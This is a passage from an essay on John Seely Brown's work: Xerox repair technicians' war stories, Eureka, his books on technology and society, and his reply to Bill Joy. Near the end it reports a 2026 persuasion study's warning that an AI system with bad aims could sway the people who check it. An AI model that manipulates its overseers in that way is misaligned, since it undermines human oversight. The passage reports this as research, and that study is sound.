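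Xerox gave the technicians manuals with decision trees, which told them to run a test and then, depending on the result, run another or replace a part. Brand traces this style of manual to the years after the Vietnam War, when fewer military-trained technicians were available and Xerox planned to hire less skilled people. Xerox dropped the plan but kept the manuals. They did not explain what the tests were for, and they could not cover the many faults that appeared after the engineers had written the manuals. Xerox had designed the 1075 for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, and some customers made six or seven times as many.

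One technician told colleagues about a fault that had taken him and a partner four hours to find. A dicorotron, one of four parts that control the electric fields in the copier, had shorted. On older machines this burned out a circuit board. A new board survived the short, but the copier shut down and showed error code E053, which could have many causes. The manual's instructions for E053 listed parts to replace but did not mention dicorotrons. The two men kept running the machine until it failed and a second code, F066, appeared beside the first. They followed the instructions for F066 to the dicorotrons and found a dead one. Anybody who had heard the story would know to wait for the second code.

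Orr called these "war stories". His 1996 book on the technicians, *Talking about Machines*, describes how they also told such stories in the middle of a repair. Two technicians might know a great deal about a broken copier without being able to make sense of it. One would recall a similar case that suggested another explanation for the same facts, and they would run a new test to check it. The customer was also part of the diagnosis, since misuse caused about half of all problems. One technician went straight to the waste bin, where he saw from the spoiled copies that the fault was different from the one the customer had reported.

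Orr's training makes him a good witness to how the technicians worked, but his observations cannot show how many hours their stories saved or how much of the talk led nowhere. Many managers at headquarters thought the technicians were wasting time by talking. According to Cox (2007), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, Brown recalled that one of Xerox's first reactions was to put up posters telling staff not to tell war stories.

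### Communities of practice

Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, turned Orr's findings into a theory of organisations, five years before Orr's book came out. They distinguish canonical practice, which is the job as manuals and organisation charts describe it, from what people actually do. The technicians did their job well by departing from the manual, and in doing so they learned and invented repairs that nobody at Xerox had thought of. Brown and Duguid conclude that working, learning and innovating are closely connected, and that a company that manages by its official descriptions of work can damage all three. They call the groups in which people work and learn in this way communities of practice, an idea they took from Lave and Wenger.

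Orr's technicians illustrate the theory well, but they may be unusual. They worked alone on unpredictable machines and badly needed one another's help, which is less true of many jobs. As Cox observes, Brown and Duguid were Xerox researchers using another Xerox researcher's study of Xerox employees.

In the book, Orr called the technicians an "occupational community", never a community of practice. The older term describes people who share an outlook because they do the same job, wherever they do it. Cox thinks he was right, since the technicians had the same work and training across the company, while a community of practice forms locally and may include people from different professions. The difference affects what a manager can do, because a company can hardly create an occupation's outlook by putting people in a group and naming it. In *Ten Years of Talking About Machines*, Orr (2006)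 insisted that the technicians' learning, stories and community all came from the work, and that nobody could understand them apart from it.

Brown therefore argued in "Research That Reinvents the Corporation", a 1991 essay in the *Harvard Business Review*, that corporate researchers should study how their company's own people work as well as invent products. According to Brown's list of publications, the *Review* reprinted the essay in three collections between 1998 and 2003.

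### Radios and Eureka

Orr himself tried to help the technicians by making it easier for them to talk to one another. In 1991 a Xerox service manager in Colorado noticed that the man repairing his furnace was chatting by radio with colleagues on other jobs. With Orr's help, he gave radios to five groups of technicians and kept managers off the radio channels. After six months the technicians said that the radios helped them find faults, share parts and train newcomers. Xerox wanted financial savings and began to consider paying for the radios by employing fewer technicians. Within a few years, though, all 25,000 of its technicians had radios.

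The better-known result was Eureka, a database of repair tips that began as an artificial intelligence project. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*, recall that the PARC team first built an expert system, a program that reasons from specialists' knowledge, that ran on a technician's laptop and diagnosed faults. Technicians who saw it in 1991 called it ingenious but of little use, because it covered only faults they could already fix. The team decided to collect the technicians' own solutions instead.

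Brown directed PARC at the time and wrote about Eureka with Duguid, but others built it. Olivier Raiman was its main designer and champion. The computer scientist Daniel Bobrow and the sociologist Jack Whalen worked on its development and wrote its history. Other PARC researchers, including Mark Shirley and David Bell, also described it. Eric Delanchy, France's leading specialist technician, helped Raiman win over his fellow technicians, and Michel Boucher did the same in Canada.

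Each tip stated a problem, its cause and a solution. One tip, for example, was to load a certain coated paper with the curl facing down, contrary to technicians' training. The author first improved the tip with a local expert. Technicians and engineers then reviewed it centrally, where they rejected bad tips and removed duplicates. Accepted tips carried the author's name. Xerox France offered to pay for tips, but the technicians helping to design the system refused because they thought payment would encourage people to write too many. Pride motivated technicians to share tips, although destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally* reports that in 1992 Raiman had found French technicians unwilling to do so because Xerox judged their districts against each other.

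The team started in France partly because it was out of headquarters' sight. In an early trial, they trained 40 technicians on Eureka and compared them with 40 similar technicians without it. After two months, the first group's parts costs and time per job were both about 10 per cent lower. Later reports generally give smaller savings. According to destinationCRM, Xerox found in its 1995 French pilot that Eureka saved technicians an average of 5 per cent of their time when they used it for a diagnosis, and 5 per cent of spending on parts. KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge* puts the French savings in parts and labour at more than 5 per cent, and adds that over 250 of the 1,300 technicians had written tips. A notice of an industry award, *Eureka!* (2000), reports repairs 5 per cent shorter but savings of 10 per cent in parts and engineers' time.

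All these figures appear to come from Xerox, which stood to benefit from good results. Xerox later sold the system as a product, and Cox found that a public relations agency the company hired in 1996 had advised it to use PARC's research to improve its image. The trial with 40 technicians in each group is the best evidence, because it had a comparison group and used Xerox's standard service measures. But it was short, and the technicians knew they were trying something new, which may have made them work harder. The 5 per cent saving in time covers only repairs in which somebody chose to consult Eureka, and these may differ from other repairs. Even so, Cox's belief that the tips saved money is reasonable.

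The savings do not show that Eureka captured what Orr had found. War stories were spoken and improvised, and often concerned a particular customer or the history of one machine. Eureka kept the technical fix and dropped most of the rest. The French trial compared technicians with and without the database, so it cannot show whether more time to talk, or more radios, would have worked as well.

Xerox's American managers accepted Eureka late and then rushed it. For the launch in June 1998 they sent out discs with a training program, although in France and Canada the system had spread because technicians showed it to each other. Eureka caught on slowly but eventually reached the whole service force. Technicians were still not paid for the time they spent writing and checking tips, and Xerox had no formal procedure for adding what they had learned to the manuals.

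## Books and essays on technology and society, and his views on AI

Brown and Duguid return to the copier technicians in *The Social Life of Information* (2000), as part of a wider argument about how people forecast the effects of technology. They wrote the book during the dotcom boom, when futurists were announcing the end of firms, universities, cities and the nation-state. Brown and Duguid called this habit "endism" and blamed it on tunnel vision, or looking only at what a technology can do and ignoring the society around it. For instance, anyone who thinks of a university as a supplier of information will expect the internet to replace it.

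One of their examples is the paperless office, which *Business Week* predicted in 1975 would soon arrive. Over the next decade, printers and copiers ran faster and for longer, and the fax machine became standard equipment. Brown and Duguid explain that paper does more than carry information. A colleague's notes in the margin of a well-thumbed report, for example, can inspire more confidence than a clean copy on a screen. The conclusion suited Brown, whose employer sold copiers, but the forecast had plainly failed by 2000. Fax machines have since become rare in most offices, which suggests that the forecasters were wrong partly because they were too early.

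Brown and Duguid used the same argument against the idea that computers would dissolve large companies. The economist Ronald Coase had explained that people form firms when a firm can organise work more cheaply than a market, where a buyer has to find a supplier, agree a contract and enforce it. Some business writers concluded that firms would shrink as computers cut these market costs. But Brown and Duguid noted that seven of the ten largest mergers in history had taken place in the first half of 1998. They accepted that computers put pressure on firms to break up, but thought these writers had extrapolated from that pressure alone and ignored the opposing ones.

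Martha Farnsworth Riche reviewed the book in "Technology and People" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2000). She objected that Brown and Duguid had shown what technology could not replace without asking what people wanted. She recalled the head of a large liquor distributor who turned down a computerised stock-planning system. He understood it, but he liked sending sales representatives to chat with shopkeepers, and their visits gave him information that the database lacked. Her objection is fair, because knowing a technology's shortcomings is not enough to predict whether people will adopt it.

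Other readers disagreed about whether the book was too hostile to networks or too friendly to them. Winter (2001), in *Book Reviews*, suspected Brown and Duguid of assuming that networking is always good. Weinberger (2017), in *The social life of info*, thought the book held up well but was "pretty sour about the Net". He saw more people building knowledge together there than Brown and Duguid had seen. Eureka supports his point, since Xerox's technicians had used that database to build knowledge together.

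### The reply to Bill Joy

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a much darker forecast in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, he warned that robots, engineered organisms and machines built at the scale of molecules (nanotechnology) might copy themselves out of control and wipe out humanity, and that small groups could make them with knowledge alone. He saw "no plan, no control, no brakes", and wanted people to give up the most dangerous research.

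Brown and Duguid replied the same month with a short essay in the *Industry Standard*, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), which they expanded into a book chapter, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They agreed that Joy saw the technology clearly, but thought he overlooked the social forces that could slow it.

Brown and Duguid began with failed nuclear forecasts. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, predicted that homes would run on uranium and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power a car. In 1974 experts still expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running in 2001. Brown and Duguid said that such forecasters count "1, 2, 3, . . . one million", as if the steps in between did not matter. The forecasters had also left out protesters, regulators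 and the coal and gas industries.

However, Joy had compared the new technologies to nuclear weapons, not nuclear power. Society slowed nuclear power but did not prevent the arms race. He pointed out that a plan for international control of atomic weapons failed after 1946, and that the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs by 1955.

Brown and Duguid's general explanation was coevolution. Governments, courts, markets and professions redirect a technology even as it changes them, so nobody can predict the result from the technology alone. They cited another failed forecast, that the internet would let people leave their employers and work for themselves. Between 1994 and 1999, the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell, the first five-year decline since 1960. This is good evidence against the forecast, but nobody had set out to cause the decline. A society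 can influence a technology in this way without being able to stop it deliberately, and Joy was asking for a way to stop it.

Their best example of people deliberately slowing a technology was the opposition to genetically modified crops. In early 1999 the industry had seemed unstoppable. Within about two years, Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, Cargill faced boycotts in Asia, and processors were rejecting grain that might contain StarLink, a modified maize. Aventis, which made StarLink, had earned less than $1 million from licensing it, and the contamination was costing the company hundreds of millions.

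These protests changed what companies planned to sell. But according to Joy's essay, more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its maize already contained genes from other species, so the protests came late. Joy had also said that he worried less about crops than about somebody using genetic engineering to make a plague, by accident or on purpose, which consumer boycotts could not prevent.

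Brown and Duguid addressed this fear more directly when they discussed replication. They argued that nothing copies itself without a suitable environment, and that people can often change the environment. An Australasian seaweed was spreading off France and California because it had found a good habitat with no predators. The native seaweeds it displaced could not organise against it, whereas people facing an epidemic can trace cases, pass health codes and teach one another to wash their hands. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently also destroys what it needs in order to spread. On artificial replicators, they relied on Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who had worked at PARC. He said that these worked only in carefully controlled surroundings and were far less adaptable than living things.

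The argument is convincing for machines that need special materials or a factory, but weaker for engineered germs, which can already live in the human body. People can respond to an outbreak, but many may die first. Brown and Duguid admitted that their argument did not make releasing a dangerous organism any less grave. They also admitted that changing an environment can do harm, as the insecticide DDT did to other species when people used it against malarial mosquitoes.

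Brown and Duguid were least worried about robots. They wrote in 2000 that computer science was "about as far as it ever was" from giving a machine a five-year-old's learning, language, common sense or social skills. They expected software agents to complement people rather than compete with them, because agents were good at sorting data but poor at judgement. They thought robots' greatest handicap was their lack of a social existence, because people learn to speak and think by living among others. They joked that artificial life would be no threat until it could enter a debate, sing in a choir or survive a committee meeting. Their argument about social existence applied the idea of situated cognition to machines.

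Finally, Brown and Duguid called for new institutions. The political scientist Robert Putnam had described how Americans responded to the upheavals of the late nineteenth century by founding bodies such as the American Red Cross and passing laws against monopolies. The nuclear age had produced the Atomic Energy Commission. Brown and Duguid wanted society to put as much energy into inventing institutions as into technology. They contrasted this with Joy's solution, which they described as individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work.

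That description was unfair to Joy. He asked scientists to take an ethical oath, but he also proposed inspections like those for biological weapons, on a far larger scale, and praised the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. He also did not think it was too late to change course. The real disagreement was about how urgent the problem was and whether some research should stop altogether. Putnam's examples don't settle this, because those institutions came after the damage had begun, and Joy argued that a society might not survive its first mistake with a technology that copies itself.

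In their reply, Brown and Duguid said repeatedly that the threats were real and that controlling them would take hard work. But they thought exaggeration was dangerous, since Thomas Malthus's fear of overpopulation had helped justify cruel treatment of the poor in nineteenth-century Britain. They described Malthus, H. G. Wells and Joy as "self-unfulfilling prophets", whose warnings help society avoid what they predict. They thanked Joy for raising the alarm and hoped society would prove him wrong.

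This is a sensible account of what warnings are for, but it makes the reply hard to test. If no disaster happens, Brown and Duguid can credit the warning, while Joy can say the danger has not yet arrived. Past successes are also a biased sample, because a civilisation that had destroyed itself would not be here to serve as a counterexample.

### The forecasts and the brakes in 2026

The comparison with a five-year-old was reasonable for machines in 2000, but the forecast that they would lack such abilities "for a long time to come" has failed for language, including debate, the first item on Brown and Duguid's list. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In one, AI systems and elite debaters, including four world champions, tried by text to change people's views on British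 policies. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

Recent results suggest that seeing is harder for machines than language and judgement, which Brown and Duguid had expected to give them the most trouble. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) gave people and AI models 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent. Newer models have since appeared, but *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) still found best scores of only 45.3 per cent for recognising text content and 50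 per cent for visual reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks and traced 53 per cent of them to perception and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning.

Joy thought that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that prediction now looks much better than Brown and Duguid's doubts. He also thought that a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything from atoms, was quite likely within twenty years. That breakthrough did not come, and Brown and Duguid were right that nobody knew a practical way to build them.

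Brown and Duguid's claim that society can apply brakes does not depend on the forecast about robots, because people might still control how they use very capable machines. The persuasion experiments provide some evidence on both sides. The brakes work through public argument, such as protests, hearings and consumer campaigns, and a machine that out-argues experts could help its owner weaken those brakes. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI system with bad aims could sway the people responsible for checking it.

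When the researchers held the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, however, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. This change in the machine's surroundings reduced its power, much as Brown and Duguid had argued about replication. But an experimenter can impose a speed limit far more easily than a government can impose one on competing companies. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body of the new kind Brown and Duguid had called for, though its research does not by itself stop the dangers it studies.

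### The later books

Brown's later books focus more on how to act when forecasting fails than on whether forecasts come true. In *The Power of Pull* (2010), Brown, John Hagel and Lang Davison criticise companies that predict demand and then assign people and materials to meet it, an approach they call push. They recommend pull, the ability to find and attract the right people and resources as the need arises.

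*A New Culture of Learning* (2011), with Douglas Thomas, applies a similar idea to education. Thomas and Brown had argued in *Learning for a World of Constant Change* (2009) that schools cannot keep up by teaching fixed knowledge, because it goes out of date almost as fast as they can teach it. In the 2011 book they value asking questions above giving answers, and recommend play within set limits, where students can use their imagination.

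*Design Unbound* (2018), written with the architect Ann Pendleton-Jullian, is about acting in a fast-changing, interconnected world, which she calls a "white water world". Brown explained the image that year to graduates of the Pardee RAND Graduate School, in *Commencement address for John Seely Brown*. A kayaker reads the surface of a river for signs of what lies beneath, and uses the currents instead of fighting them. Many public problems are similar because nobody can understand them without trying a solution, and each attempt changes the problem. Brown also said that the half-life of a skill seemed to be shrinking to five years or less, but he gave no source for the figure.

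### AlphaGo and collective intelligence

In the same address Brown described how AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had changed his mind about what was possible. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Brown called this "a major awakening" and said that for him it marked the beginning of the twenty-first century. AlphaGo had learned to play well enough to surprise champions. Brown did not mention that, sixteen years before the match, he and Duguid had written that an inability to learn in any significant way held robots back.

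Brown hoped that people would turn AI into IA (intelligence augmentation), systems that extend human ability. His evidence that AI could do this came mostly from a documentary about Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo. Lee said the games had helped him grow, and Fan Hui, a European champion who had played many practice games against AlphaGo, said he saw the world differently. Brown added that Lee won every tournament game he played in the next two months. A short winning run by a player who was already among the best is weak evidence that playing AlphaGo had improved him. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even the top player could not beat AI.

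Brown also considered darker possibilities. He quoted Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, who asked what would happen to human consciousness if AI's decisions went beyond what people could explain. Brown suggested that AI might be both beauty and beast. His concerns were about meaning and politics, though, and he did not return to Joy's question of human survival.

Brown and four co-authors developed the hope for augmentation in *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (Kehler, Page and colleagues, 2025). They propose that AI should take part in a group's discussion and also organise what the group knows. They criticise the view of AI as an independent mind, because it learns from documents that people wrote and from people's judgements of its answers. A machine without a social life of its own can still learn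 a great deal from the written record of people's social lives, which may help to explain why Brown and Duguid were wrong about language.

In the proposed system, participants submit ideas anonymously, so that others judge the idea and not the person's rank. Participants then compare ideas in pairs, and the software turns their choices into scores. In the paper's example, ten people choose between three shapes for a spatula handle. Seven prefer A to B, six prefer A to C and eight prefer B to C. The method finds the scores that make these choices most likely, which are about 0.5 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.15 for C. The scores show how strongly the group prefers each handle, as well as the order. Under another rule, minimum regret, the group keeps trying some unfamiliar options so that it does not miss a much better one.

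Kehler and his colleagues report no test of whether groups decide better with this system than without it. Their main example is a healthcare project in which drug companies, insurers, patients' groups and others used an early version. The project produced the idea of treating healthcare as an asset instead of an expense, but a privacy agreement keeps them from showing the details, and they do not say whether anybody put it into practice. They also claim that the system is nearly impossible to manipulate, but they report no attempt to manipulate it. Thomas Kehler, the lead author, is chief scientist of CrowdSmart, which sells a platform for this kind of work and supplied the technology in the examples. The proposal is plausible, but it needs a trial by somebody with no stake in the company.

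Brown has continued to talk about AI as a matter of learning. In May 2025, in *Reading the Context*, an episode of the podcast Future Fluent, he said that it no longer made sense to look for "the solution", or even the right prompt. His website lists "Coevolution (Human+ AI)" among his current interests. In *The Socio-Technical Vision Silicon Valley Left Behind*, Toole describes a lunch at which Brown stressed how people interact with technology, and names him as a co-founder of Team Human, a group that plans to measure how AI affects human agency. Brown appears to have made no public statement in 2025 or 2026 on whether AI could threaten human survival.
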